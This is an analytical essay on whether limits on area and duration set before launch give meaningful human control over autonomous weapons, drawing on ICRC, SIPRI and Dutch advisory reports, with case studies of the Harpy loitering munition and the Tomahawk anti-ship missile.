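# Limits on Area and Duration as a Form of Human Control over Autonomous Weapons

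## The argument that limits set before launch keep people in control

An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses a definition like this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), and many states share it. The definition depends on what the weapon does, regardless of how sophisticated it is. It includes land mines, ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, and some loitering munitions, which are expendable armed aircraft that can circle over an area before diving on a target. It excludes missiles that steer themselves towards a target a person has picked, and software that only recommends targets to a commander.

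Some of this dates back at least to the Second World War. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a joint report by two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and a committee on questions of international law (CAVV), begins with a German torpedo from that war. The torpedo ran 400 metres after launch, switched on a set of microphones and then followed the sound of a ship's propeller.

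Since 2014 states have debated autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Much of the debate has centred on the phrase "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British organisation Article 36 with making the phrase central, as a demand for human control over individual attacks. A common answer is that people already have such control because they decide before launch what kind of target the weapon may hit, where, and for how long.

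### From activation to strike

Before launch, the user or a planner further up the chain of command sets limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. The type of target is defined by a target profile, a generalised sensor pattern such as the radar signature, shape or speed of a class of military vehicle. Once activated, the weapon operates without further human input. Its sensors measure heat, light, movement, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals, and a reading that matches the profile triggers a strike.

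Suppose an officer activates a weapon to strike one model of air-defence radar within a square twenty kilometres on a side, for two hours. The officer knows what the weapon will search for and where it can go, but not which radar, if any, will trigger a strike, when that will happen, or what will be near the radar at that time. The radar may be on an empty ridge or in the yard of a clinic.

This gap matters because of three principles of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require attackers to verify targets,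 minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. All three require contextual judgment, meaning a person's assessment of whether a particular attack is lawful and right in the circumstances at that time and place. The ICRC holds that people cannot hand this judgment over to a machine process. If so, and if nobody can intervene after activation, the officer has to make the judgment beforehand, when the circumstances of the strike are still unknown.

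### The argument in steps

Writers commonly distinguish a person "in the loop", who picks the targets, from a person "on the loop", who watches a weapon pick its own and can step in. A person "out of the loop" can do neither once the weapon is active. The Dutch councils accepted these labels but thought them misleading, because they refer only to a narrow loop, the selection and engagement of a specific target. That loop is part of a larger targeting process, in which people set objectives, choose a type of target and a weapon, consider the consequences for civilians and plan the mission. The councils called this process the wider loop and held that people play a crucial part in it even when they are out of the narrow one. Their example was the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that finds and attacks radars.

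As a series of claims, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person picks a type of target that the law allows the force to attack.
2. That person, or the staff behind the decision, checks the area and keeps the time short enough for the check to stay good.
3. The weapon strikes only what matches the profile, inside that area and before that time runs out.
4. Every strike therefore carries out a decision that a person made, and the person remains in control of it and answerable for it.

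On the third claim, the councils wrote that "in reality, the weapon does not make any decisions." It acts under rules that people wrote, in response to signals that its sensors pick up. The councils conceded that the user has less control after activation than a rifleman or a fighter pilot has, and that the definitive decision to use force is made earlier, when the weapon is deployed and activated. A commander deciding at that point must know how likely the system is to misread its sensors, and whether its software could allow attacks on false targets. The councils acknowledged that their argument presupposes a weapon whose behaviour people can foresee well enough.

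Others reached similar conclusions from military procedure. In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) argued that states may lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they follow steps like those in NATO doctrine and people still make the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapons in the circumstances at the time. *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives a practical reason for letting control rest with the commander's decision to use the weapon: requiring an operator to authorise every attack would lose some of the benefit of autonomy, because human deliberation at that stage can be slower.

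Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch scholar of military targeting, is close to this group but not quite part of it. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that any account of human control should start from how armed forces actually choose and attack targets. That supports the idea of a wider loop, but it does not establish that a limit on area or time is enough. These sources are also not wholly independent, since Ekelhof attended the Dutch committee's meetings as an observer, and Roorda thanked both her and Terry Gill, a member of the committee, for their comments.

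The same two councils updated their advice in a new report, also called *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021). They concluded that nobody can deploy fully autonomous weapon systems in accordance with humanitarian law, that states must therefore prohibit them, and that semi-autonomous systems need better regulation. The 2015 report had already treated "fully autonomous weapons" separately, as a possible long-term development, and had reserved the phrase "beyond the wider loop" for weapons that would exclude people from the targeting process altogether. A ban on those weapons is compatible with the view that a person who sets the bounds of a radar-hunting munition controls it, though it shows that the councils that backed this view also thought autonomy could go too far.

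### Controls on the weapon, the environment and the supervisor

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) sort the available measures for human control by what a person controls. Limits set before launch are one part of this larger scheme.

Controls on the weapon restrict its target type, the area and period in which it operates, and the effects of its munitions. They include fail-safe mechanisms that make the weapon shut down, fly back or destroy itself if it leaves its bounds or malfunctions. Controls on the environment keep civilians away. For example, a navy might declare an exclusion zone, an air-defence crew might warn off civilian aircraft by radio, or an army might put up fences and signs. Control through human–machine interaction means that a person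 supervises the weapon while it operates and can veto a strike or deactivate it.

The wider-loop argument rests on controls on the weapon, helped by whatever planners know or can arrange about the environment. According to Boulanin and colleagues, these can rarely replace the supervisor. Their report grew out of a June 2019 workshop where experts disagreed about the future. Some thought better technology might one day reduce the need for a user's control during an attack, while others thought the law requires human judgment however capable the machine becomes. Both groups accepted that users should, at a minimum, combine controls on the weapon, controls on the environment and human supervision. When participants worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, no single mix of controls suited every situation. The report makes an exception for unsupervised use only for weapons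 aimed at objects, and only where the limits on the weapon and the control of its surroundings already give the user sufficient certainty that the attack will put no protected person or object at risk.

The exception is a concession to the Dutch argument, but a demanding one, because whether a time or area limit is adequate then depends on what is in the area.

Supervision has weaknesses too, which helps to explain why armed forces are drawn to limits they can set in advance. Human attention drifts, and people come to trust a reliable machine too much. It also takes a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for a safe ratio of people to machines,

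*N*ₕ = *N*ᵥ + *N*ₚ + 1,

where *N*ₕ is the number of people needed, *N*ᵥ the number of vehicles, *N*ₚ the number of payloads they carry, and the final 1 a safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need twenty-one people. Yet one of the military attractions of autonomy, as the ICRC noted in *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), is that fewer operators can run more machines; another is that the machines can work where communications fail. Both attractions pull against continuous supervision.

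The SIPRI and ICRC report understates the problem when it says that all existing autonomous weapons operate under direct human supervision. The same chapter calls supervision of land mines impossible and says only that "most" loitering munitions are meant to have a supervisor. The ICRC later wrote, more carefully, that an operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time, though it too set mines apart as a weapon that armies have used far less restrictively. Human control over the unsupervised weapons has to depend mainly on limits set in advance.

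### A judgment made in advance

The main objection to this argument accepts that setting limits is a human judgment, but holds that the judgment is sound only while the facts behind it remain true. For example, a house stops being a military objective when the enemy troops move out, and civilians may walk into a street that was empty earlier. Boulanin and colleagues call the continuing validity of the user's assumptions fundamental to the lawfulness of the attack, and they point out that hours, days, weeks or even months can pass between activation and strike.

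A limit on area and duration restricts where and when the weapon can act on an outdated judgment, but it does not update that judgment. If a family drives up to the radar in the second hour, the two-hour limit does not prevent the strike, because it has not yet expired. A shorter period lowers the chance that something relevant will change, but by how much depends on the place. Relevant changes are much more likely during an hour over a market town than during an hour over open sea. No number of minutes or square kilometres is safe in itself, so the second step of the argument, that the time is "short enough", leaves most of the difficulty unresolved.

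In 2016 the ICRC asked whether the control people have while developing a weapon, and again when deciding to deploy and activate it, is enough to make up for little or no control while the weapon selects and attacks targets. Boulanin and colleagues answered in 2020 that involvement in earlier stages cannot replace measures at the point of use that let users judge the specific attack. Their answer leaves some room for bounds, since an officer who sets them for a particular mission, with current knowledge of a particular place, is acting at the point of use. It leaves much less room for a target list that a headquarters approved a month earlier. The phrase "wider loop" covers both cases, which is a weakness. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of these weapons, count the Dutch approach among the "overly permissive"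 ones because it places control at the planning stage. They do not conclude that a person must approve everything. Their wider complaint is that any single formula applied to all weapons and all uses will be too loose or too strict.

Advocates of meaningful human control have not always meant physical control of the weapon. According to an essay published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Richard Moyes's earliest version of the idea did not entail it. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Heather Roff and Moyes for Article 36, asks whether people should control the technology itself or the wider situation in which someone uses it. The disagreement with the Dutch councils is therefore narrower than it sounds, and is largely about what counts as an individual attack. The officer has judged the attack if the whole two-hour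 mission counts as one, but if each strike is a separate attack, the officer has judged only a description that several different events might fit.

Some critics would object even if the facts stayed the same after launch. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, told a meeting of treaty members in 2016 that letting machines determine when and where to use force against people "is to reduce those humans to objects". Boulanin and colleagues, referring to the roboticist Noel Sharkey, describe a strict version of this position in which a person must reason affirmatively about every use of force. That requirement would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that shoot only at unoccupied objects such as rockets. No limit on area or duration could answer this kind of objection, which is strongest when the target is a person and rather weaker when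 it is an unmanned radar.

### Artillery, bombs and earlier judgments

Defenders of limits have a good reply to the objection about outdated information. Soldiers routinely act on earlier judgments. A gun crew fires at coordinates without seeing the target, and a cruise missile may fly for an hour or more towards a building that an analyst identified days earlier. If control requires a new judgment at the moment of impact, much of modern warfare lacks it.

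Ekelhof describes a case of this kind in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs, on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off the pilot receives a package with a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage and a recommended mix of weapons. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted the target. The pilot flies to the zone from which the bomb can reach the target, the computer suggests when to drop the bomb, and the pilot presses the release. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers intelligence about it or carries out a legal analysis.

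Article 36, which Ekelhof quotes, has said that pressing a button on a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not enough for meaningful control. Ekelhof thinks that asking whether the pilot exercises such control is the wrong question, because control is distributed over many people at many points. She asks instead whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. Her account is persuasive as a description, and it shows that a weapon does not escape human control merely because nobody is watching when it hits. But Boulanin and colleagues note that spreading decisions over many people may also weaken the moral responsibility of each.

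The comparison fails on a different point, the choice of target. In the F-16 case, somebody looked at that compound and estimated the harm to its neighbours. The judgment may be old by the time the bomb lands, but it was about the thing the bomb hits. With an autonomous weapon, it is possible that nobody has considered the object it strikes, or its neighbours, except as members of a class.

A gunner has to be right about one place at one time, usually a minute or so ahead. The officer in the radar example has authorised strikes anywhere in 400 square kilometres at any point in 120 minutes. That makes 48,000 combinations of one square kilometre and one minute, and the officer has in effect vouched for any of them in which something matches the profile. The count is crude, since most of the combinations will contain nothing like a radar, but it shows that the officer relies on a general statement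 where the gunner relies on a particular one. General statements can be safe. A warship far from any air route may be right to assume that "anything out here that flies at us at this speed is a missile", but such statements can also fail in ways the user never pictured.

A second difference is that an autonomous weapon's surroundings can send it to the wrong place. The weapon responds to them by design, so it could head for a lorry whose outline resembles its target's. A satellite-guided bomb goes to its coordinates whatever stands there, though jamming or false satellite signals may throw it off.

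Artillery fire can also rest on an outdated judgment, for example when a crew fires on coordinates checked the day before in a town where people move about. The precedent of artillery shows that acting on earlier judgments is normal, but not that those judgments are always good enough. Long flight times are a worry for ordinary missiles too. The Dutch councils mention that operators can give the latest land-attack version of the Tomahawk cruise missile a new target in flight.

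### Four questions for any case

In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the ICRC asks when users could be reasonably certain that only lawful targets will trigger the weapon and that civilians will not suffer disproportionate harm. Limits set before launch are meant to provide that certainty. Whether they do must be judged for each weapon and each place, and four questions help with that judgment.

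A false trigger is a strike set off by something other than the kind of target the user intended. The risk depends heavily on how distinctive the target is. In the ICRC's examples, a merchant ship is unlikely to set off a weapon tuned to the signature of a type of military submarine, but civilians fleeing in utility trucks could easily set off one meant for similar trucks that soldiers have taken over. Hacking and bad weather add to the risk, as do decoys, which an enemy has a strong incentive to use.

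An autonomous weapon can harm civilians even when it hits exactly what its user wanted it to hit, such as a radar in a clinic yard. The risk depends on who can enter the area while the weapon is active, how far the blast and fragments reach, and whether anyone can keep people out. Keeping people out is easier at sea or in the air than in a town.

The military reason for attacking an object can lapse, and this is more likely for some targets than for others. Objects that are military objectives by nature, such as warships and air-defence radars, tend to remain worth attacking from one hour to the next. Others become targets through their use, purpose or location. A civilian vehicle carrying soldiers to the front is a target while it carries them, but usually not at other times. A target profile can record the vehicle's shape but not the reason it is a target.

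One of the four questions is whether anyone can find out that circumstances have changed and act in time. This requires both a view of the target area and a recall link, through which a person can call off or redirect the weapon after launch. Either is of little use without the other, and an enemy may jam either. A timer that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself limits how long the danger lasts, but it does not stop the weapon if circumstances change before the timer runs out. If no one can find out about a change, or no one can intervene, the user needs satisfactory answers to the other three questions at activation, and those answers have to stay true for as long as the weapon is active.

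## Harpy: hours over a chosen area, waiting for a radar

The Harpy, the Dutch councils' example, is a propeller-driven aircraft a little over two metres long with a warhead in its body. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes it to destroy the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. Kelsey Atherton, a military technology journalist, writes in Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* that the United States lost more than 200 aircraft to such missiles in Vietnam alone. American crews responded with "Wild Weasel" flights, in which a lead aircraft drew out a missile battery so that others could locate and attack it. A loitering munition can do both jobs without exposing a pilot.

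### One mission from launch to dive

A crew launches the Harpy from a canister on land or on a ship. IAI advertises that the crew can do this "without prior intelligence on the target's location". The crew must supply an area and a description of the signals to attack.

Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a study that catalogues 24 of these weapons, report that the Harpy then flies to the loitering area along a programmed route or by satellite coordinates. It circles there while its seeker compares radar transmissions with frequency bands that the crew specified beforehand. If a transmission matches, the Harpy turns towards the source, follows the signal and explodes on it, without anyone having to approve the attack. Palladyne AI's vendor page, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, adds that the dive can be shallow or steep and can come from any direction.

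The radar's operators can interrupt the attack by switching the radar off. According to Bode and Watts, the Harpy can then abort automatically and go back to circling. This helps the attacker, because if the operators keep the radar off for fear of a Harpy, it cannot guide missiles at the aircraft that follow. The enemy also largely determines when the strike happens, because an officer may activate the Harpy hours before a radar crew decides to transmit. The automatic abort responds only to the loss of the signal, so a bus pulling up beside the radar would not trigger it.

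It is less clear what happens to a Harpy that finds no radar before its fuel runs out. Neither the manufacturer's product page nor its brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), covers this. Atherton mentions that some loitering munitions can land inert and fly again, but does not name the Harpy among them. The question matters to people on the ground because an aircraft that comes down with a live warhead is far more dangerous than one that disarms itself.

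### Endurance, range and warhead

Published figures for the Harpy are inconsistent, partly because writers use one name for two generations of aircraft. *Loitering Munitions*, a 2017 Center for the Study of the Drone survey by Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel, separates the original Harpy of 1990 from the Harpy NG of 2016. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) predates the NG, and *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) repeats figures for the older aircraft. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) covers both versions.

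| Version | Source | Endurance | Range | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Center for the Study of the Drone | 2 hours | 400 km | 32 kg |
| Harpy | Scharre and Horowitz | at least 2.7 hours | 500 km | not given |
| Harpy | Scharre | over 2.5 hours | 500 km | not given |
| Harpy | StrategyPage | 6 hours | not given | 23 kg |
| Harpy NG | Center for the Study of the Drone | 9 hours | not given | 15 kg |
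| Harpy NG | StrategyPage | 9 hours | not given | not given |

The outlying row, with six hours and 23 kilograms, matches the Center's figures for the Harop, a later IAI design whose operator selects the target through a camera. StrategyPage also says the older Harpy has video cameras, whereas Bode and Watts treat the camera as the feature that distinguishes the Harop. StrategyPage has probably confused the two aircraft.

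Scharre and Horowitz calculated the 2.7 hours in the table by dividing a maximum range of 500 kilometres by a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour. A Harpy flying more slowly would stay up longer, if its fuel allowed, but the flight to the search area uses up some of the range. At top speed, a Harpy that flew 200 kilometres to reach its area would have a little over an hour and a half left for circling.

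Nine hours is the better assumption for a current Harpy's endurance. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) and Palladyne AI both give that figure, and Bode and Watts found it in IAI's advertising. All of these numbers describe how long the fuel lasts. Neither the brochure nor the product page mentions a timer that would let a user choose two hours instead of nine.

### Sales and combat record

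Bode and Watts list China, India, South Korea and Turkey as buyers of the Harpy, with Chile as a suspected fifth. Scharre counts Chile without qualification. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018), a Washington think tank, also counts five buyers and adds that China has reportedly reverse-engineered a version. A longer list from the Center for the Study of the Drone includes Azerbaijan, Germany, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, but it groups the Harpy with the Harop, so it does not show which of the two each country bought.

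The Harpy's combat record is much thinner than the advertising suggests. In an October 2025 brochure, IAI claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" but names no war and gives no number of strikes. It also claims more than 40 years of field experience for the weapon, which the Center dates to 1990. Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether any force has ever used the Harpy in its autonomous mode. IAI's claim of success includes no count of misses or bystanders harmed, so it cannot serve as a record of civilian harm.

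The better-known reports concern the Harop or do not distinguish it from the Harpy. In April 2016 Azerbaijan published footage that appeared to show a Harop over Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenia's defence ministry claimed that the aircraft had hit a bus full of volunteers and killed seven. The Center for the Study of the Drone describes these reports as unconfirmed. It also says that an aircraft shot down three days later resembled a Harop, but labels a photograph of wreckage from that month as a Harpy. Atherton reports that both sides used loitering munitions when the war resumed in 2020, and that Azerbaijan had particular success against Armenia's older air defences, but does not attribute any particular strike to the Harpy.

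In May 2025 India's defence ministry said its forces had struck air-defence radars at several places in Pakistan, but it did not name the weapon. Pakistan's military said it had shot down Israeli-made Harops. Both claims come from parties to the fighting, but together they make it likely that India used Harops. They do not establish that a Harpy was used, or that one selected a radar by itself.

### HARM, and where Scharre draws the line

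The American High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) also homes in on radars. It has a range of about 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so Scharre and Horowitz calculate that it is in the air for roughly four and a half minutes. A Harpy with nine hours of fuel can stay in the air about 120 times as long.

Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military technology, calls the Harpy fully autonomous and the HARM semi-autonomous because "it is freedom, not intelligence, that defines an autonomous weapon." He and Horowitz acknowledge that a loitering munition's sensor and algorithm may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's, and CNAS's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) describes the technology behind the Harpy as decades old and not particularly sophisticated.

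He reasons that because a HARM cannot wait for a target, a pilot who fires one without a particular radar in mind will probably waste it. The pilot therefore chooses a radar before firing the missile at it. The Harpy can search for hours, so its crew can sensibly launch it without knowing of any particular radar. The crew decides to destroy whatever enemy radars are in the area, and the Harpy selects which one to attack.

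The test in this argument is whether a person decided on the specific target. Time and area are evidence of that, but they are not conclusive. Suppose a pilot fires a HARM towards a ridge where analysts expect one of several radars to switch on. Nobody has chosen which radar the missile will hit, even though it flies for only minutes. Now suppose analysts locate one radar, and a crew sends a Harpy to circle tightly around it until it transmits. A person has chosen that target, although the Harpy may have hours of fuel left.

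Ordinary use may fall somewhere between these cases. Bode and Watts quote a description of the first loitering munitions as weapons to "hit targets that you know are there, but not exactly where". A force that has followed a missile battery for weeks may know which unit it belongs to and how it operates, and lack only its current location. That force has a much more specific target in mind than radars in general. Scharre and Horowitz allow for such differences in a note, where they write that one must examine the doctrine and procedures for a weapon as well as its technical specifications.

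Duration and area alone therefore cannot distinguish the two weapons, but they do affect the consequences of a wrong guess about where a radar is. A pilot who fires a HARM at a radar that is not there will usually waste the missile and hit nothing, because it has no time to look for another target. Making the same mistake with a Harpy gives it hours to find another transmitter. Its users therefore have to limit that risk through procedure, whereas the HARM's short flight limits it automatically.

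Duration also matters regardless of how a weapon is labelled. An expert interviewed for *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war*, published by the defence technology publication C4ISRNET, argued that the gap between the human decision and the machine's action should be as short as possible. For a homing missile, that gap is only the flight to the target, but for the Harpy it includes the whole search.

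The word "fully" in Scharre's label also depends on nobody being able to intervene after launch. Bode and Watts report that the Harpy acquired a datalink for remote target designation in the early 2000s, and that IAI advertises a communication range of 200 kilometres. A Harpy whose crew could watch and halt an attack would be a supervised weapon in Scharre's scheme, though IAI still sells the aircraft as "fully autonomous". The label fits a particular configuration and way of using the Harpy, and knowing that a force has the Harpy is not enough to tell which configuration it has or how it uses it.

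### Why a radar suits limits set in advance

If limits set before launch can work anywhere on land, they should work against air-defence radars, which are military objectives by nature. Even critics of autonomous weapons allow for such targets. Bode and Watts, following the ICRC, want states to confine autonomous targeting to military objectives by nature, and they also want to keep it out of populated areas.

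A radar also has to emit signals to work. When it searches the sky, it sends out pulses whose frequency, length and spacing engineers can measure and record in advance. A tank can sit silent under a tree, which is why Scharre calls tanks harder targets than radars. Farm lorries, buses and people emit nothing like a radar's pulses, so the ICRC's concern about confusing military and civilian utility trucks does not arise.

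The weapon's response to those pulses can be equally simple. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, places Harpy-class munitions among weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades. It contrasts newer autonomous technology with older systems that run on fixed rules, whose behaviour people can in principle specify completely. A user of such a weapon can know beforehand which signals will set it off. Each aircraft carries one warhead and can strike only once, and the danger also ends when its fuel runs out. Atherton likens anti-radar loitering munitions to mines in the air, but notes that a mine can stay in place far longer than an aircraft can fly.

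The Harpy has an advantage over the satellite-guided bomb. A mobile radar may drive away after somebody has checked its coordinates, leaving the bomb to hit an empty field or somebody else's lorry. The Harpy follows a signal that is live during the attack, so its seeker rechecks one of the facts the officer relied on, that a matching transmitter is working in that place. This answers part of the objection about outdated judgments, and does so better than the comparison with artillery.

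Fixed rules make Harpy's response to a signal predictable, but they don't determine which signals the enemy and everyone else will send during the next nine hours, or from where.

### Other transmitters

The seeker detects radar emissions, which can come from sources other than the radar the crew had in mind. Airports, weather services and merchant ships also use radar, some of it in the same broad frequency bands as military sets. How serious this is depends on how finely the Harpy compares signals. Frequency bands, the criterion that Bode and Watts mention, would be a coarse filter on their own. Checking the pattern of the pulses as well would be much more selective. IAI advertises "wide RF coverage", meaning that the seeker can receive many kinds of radar, and StrategyPage reports that the NG can identify more kinds than its predecessor. A commander would also need to know how often the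 weapon picks the wrong target, but the brochure gives no error rate.

Even if a signal matched the target profile perfectly, the match would identify only the type of radar, not its owner. Armenia and Azerbaijan both inherited Soviet air-defence equipment, so their radars may emit similar signals, and a neutral neighbour may own the same model. The limit on area therefore has to keep the weapon away from radars that do not belong to the enemy.

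Limiting the area may restrict where the Harpy attacks less than it appears to. The aircraft circles inside the chosen area, but radar signals can reach it from far outside. Unless the software also blocks attacks on targets beyond the boundary, the area only determines where the search begins. The boundary also depends on how accurately the aircraft can track its position. Palladyne AI claims that the Harpy works where an enemy has disrupted satellite navigation. If the aircraft then relies on measuring its own movements, as aircraft without satellite signals commonly do, small errors will build up over a long flight.

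A state may use the same radar to manage airliners and to watch for hostile aircraft, and its pulses will be the same in either role. Only its use could make such a radar a legitimate target, and destroying it could endanger passengers in the air. The attacker can leave that type of radar off the list of permitted signals, but only if it thinks of this before launch and is willing to spare radars of the same type that serve only the military.

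Deception is the risk most specific to radar targets, since anyone who knows which signals the Harpy seeks can try to imitate them. This takes only a transmitter that produces convincing pulses, not a convincing copy of a radar. Atherton, drawing on a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, warns that misleading data could make a loitering munition crash away from its target, or possibly even return to its launch site, but gives no case of this happening to a Harpy. If a decoy stands among houses, a strike on it would harm only the residents and destroy nothing of military value.

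### Homes, roads and late arrivals

A genuine enemy air-defence radar can stand next to a block of flats, and its signal is the same there as in the desert. Published warhead weights range from 15 to 32 kilograms, which is small compared with many aircraft bombs but more than enough to kill people near the radar. According to the brochure, the vertical dive maximises lethality, but this describes the effect on the target and doesn't show that people nearby would be safe.

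If a radar is fixed on a concrete base, the officer can study what is nearby before the mission. But many air-defence radars are mobile, and officers send a Harpy because these radars are hard to locate. The officer therefore has to consider every place in the area where a radar might stop and transmit during the mission. For example, staff check an area at eight in the morning and find the only known radar on open ground. At noon its crew drives it to the edge of a village, and at three in the afternoon it begins to transmit. A Harpy with nine hours of endurance is still overhead. It identifies the radar correctly, but the morning's estimate of civilian harm no longer applies because it assumed the radar was on open ground.

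People can also come near the radar after launch without changing its signal. Radars have crews, who work near other people, and a blast aimed at the radar can hit any of them. Atherton's description of attacks on radars and missile sites as "military hardware destroying military hardware" is a fair contrast with robots that target people, but it leaves out this danger.

Limiting the area can help here if the user chooses an empty one, such as a desert. Over farmland with villages every few kilometres, an officer could limit the area to the parts without houses, but the enemy could then park its radars beside the houses.

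The military reason for the attack is the least likely to lapse. The exceptions are rare but serious. A ceasefire may take effect while the aircraft is circling, or the attacker's own troops may capture the radar and keep it running.

### Finding out in time

Each of these changes would be manageable if somebody could see it and call the Harpy off. But IAI markets the aircraft as "fire and forget", and the optional datalink solves only part of the problem. If Bode and Watts are right that the Harpy has no camera, its operator would receive information about transmissions but not about a family beside the transmitter. That information would have to come from a satellite, another drone or people on the ground. It would be hard to get, because forces send the Harpy into defended airspace where other aircraft cannot safely fly.

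Jamming adds to this because, as Atherton points out, these weapons are most useful where the enemy disrupts communications. An attacker could use the Harpy only in empty areas and other weapons elsewhere.

Manufacturers have largely put an operator back in control. Many current models reportedly require a person to approve the strike, and *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, gives the presence of civilians on the ground as one reason. IAI sells one such model, the Mini Harpy, which has an hour's endurance, a range of 100 kilometres and a 7-kilogram warhead. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises a "Man in the Loop" "to avoid collateral damage", while the company's brochure for the full-sized Harpy does not.

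## The Tomahawk anti-ship missile: how risk grows with time and area

The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, an American cruise missile of the 1980s, flew far beyond the horizon with no link to the ship that launched it, searched for the target and attacked what its seeker found. The ship's crew had less choice of search area than a Harpy's crew, because the area depended on how far the target could have sailed since it was last seen. Ships cross open water at known speeds, so simple geometry is enough to calculate how quickly a sighting goes out of date.

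### Searching for a ship that has moved

A large warship's own sensors reach about 30 nautical miles across the sea, and a submarine's reach about 10. *Outlaw Shark*, Holland's history of the American effort to hit ships beyond those distances, describes how an earlier missile, the Harpoon, did so with simple guidance. The first Harpoons had a range of about 60 miles. They flew to a point near the target's reported position, switched on their seekers and attacked. Simple guidance was enough because the flight was too short for the target to get far.

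The Tomahawk's developers at first planned a range of 140 miles. Soviet anti-ship missiles could fly 250 miles, so Rear Admiral Walter Locke, who ran the cruise missile project, pushed for more, and a different engine increased the range to more than 300 nautical miles. Because a longer flight gave the target more time to move, the missile needed a way to search for it when it arrived. Locke modeled the search on the American scout bombers at the Battle of Midway, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory worked out the search patterns in 1975.

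A mission began when a satellite, a patrol aircraft or some other distant source reported an enemy ship. The launching crew planned the whole flight. The missile then flew towards the target's likely position, steering by measuring its own movements. The Submarine Review, an American journal of submarine warfare, mentions a range gate that determined when the homing radar switched on. This limited the area in a sense, because the missile could not home on anything it passed before that point.

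The missile began to weave from side to side some distance before it reached the target's expected position. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a reference page on the missile's versions, a passive receiver scanned for enemy radar emissions while an active radar much like the Harpoon's locked on to a ship. If the target kept its own radars off, the seeker could use only the radar echo, which is weak evidence of whose ship it is.

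In a test in December 1976, the missile flew 175 nautical miles towards its target and then another 173 in a search pattern before finding it, 240 miles from the launch point. Holland calls this the first long-range flight by an anti-ship cruise missile without a link to a controller. The U.S. Naval Institute (2016) gives the Tomahawk's speed as Mach 0.75, or roughly 490 knots near sea level. At that speed, the test flight would have taken about 43 minutes, half of them spent searching. The missile found a distant ship by itself, but Holland mentions no other ships in the area, so the test is not evidence that the missile could tell its target from other ships.

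### Why the Navy gave it up

The Navy put the missile on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, before it had a good way to tell crews where to aim. Hess and Holland's *Before and After Outlaw Shark* reports that exercises in the 1970s and early 1980s had exposed three faults in the targeting system. Its sensors missed some of the ships around the target, which "might unintentionally decoy the missile". Reports typically took 20 minutes or more to arrive. Updates came once or at most twice an hour, too seldom to track the target or the ships around it with confidence.

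When the missile was newly deployed, an article in The Submarine Review warned that if a target 200 miles away could turn in any direction, the missile would have to search with its radar on, which would alert the target and make the missile easier to shoot down. The article also warned of the political implications of attacking a ship that nobody had clearly identified, and of hitting the wrong one by accident. It proposed moving the decision to attack from the submarine's captain to a headquarters ashore that had more information, rather than giving up the missile.

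Elsewhere, the same article suggested that a crew could fire the missile knowing little about the target's position. In its example, a coast watcher sees an enemy cruiser leave port, and two days later a submarine hears a large, fast warship on a bearing where the cruiser could be. The captain does not know the range but fires along the bearing, allowing for the cruiser's estimated course and speed, with the missile's seeker on for the whole flight. The article rated the chance of a hit as good whether the cruiser was 60 or 180 miles away. It did not mention the other ships that the seeker might find along 180 miles of sea.

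The missile was not in service for long. In *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2*, an essay critical of the Navy's choices, Filipoff estimates that the Navy had bought only about 600 by 1995, and says that it converted them into land-attack missiles after the Cold War. Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*, a less authoritative source, dates the withdrawal to 1994.

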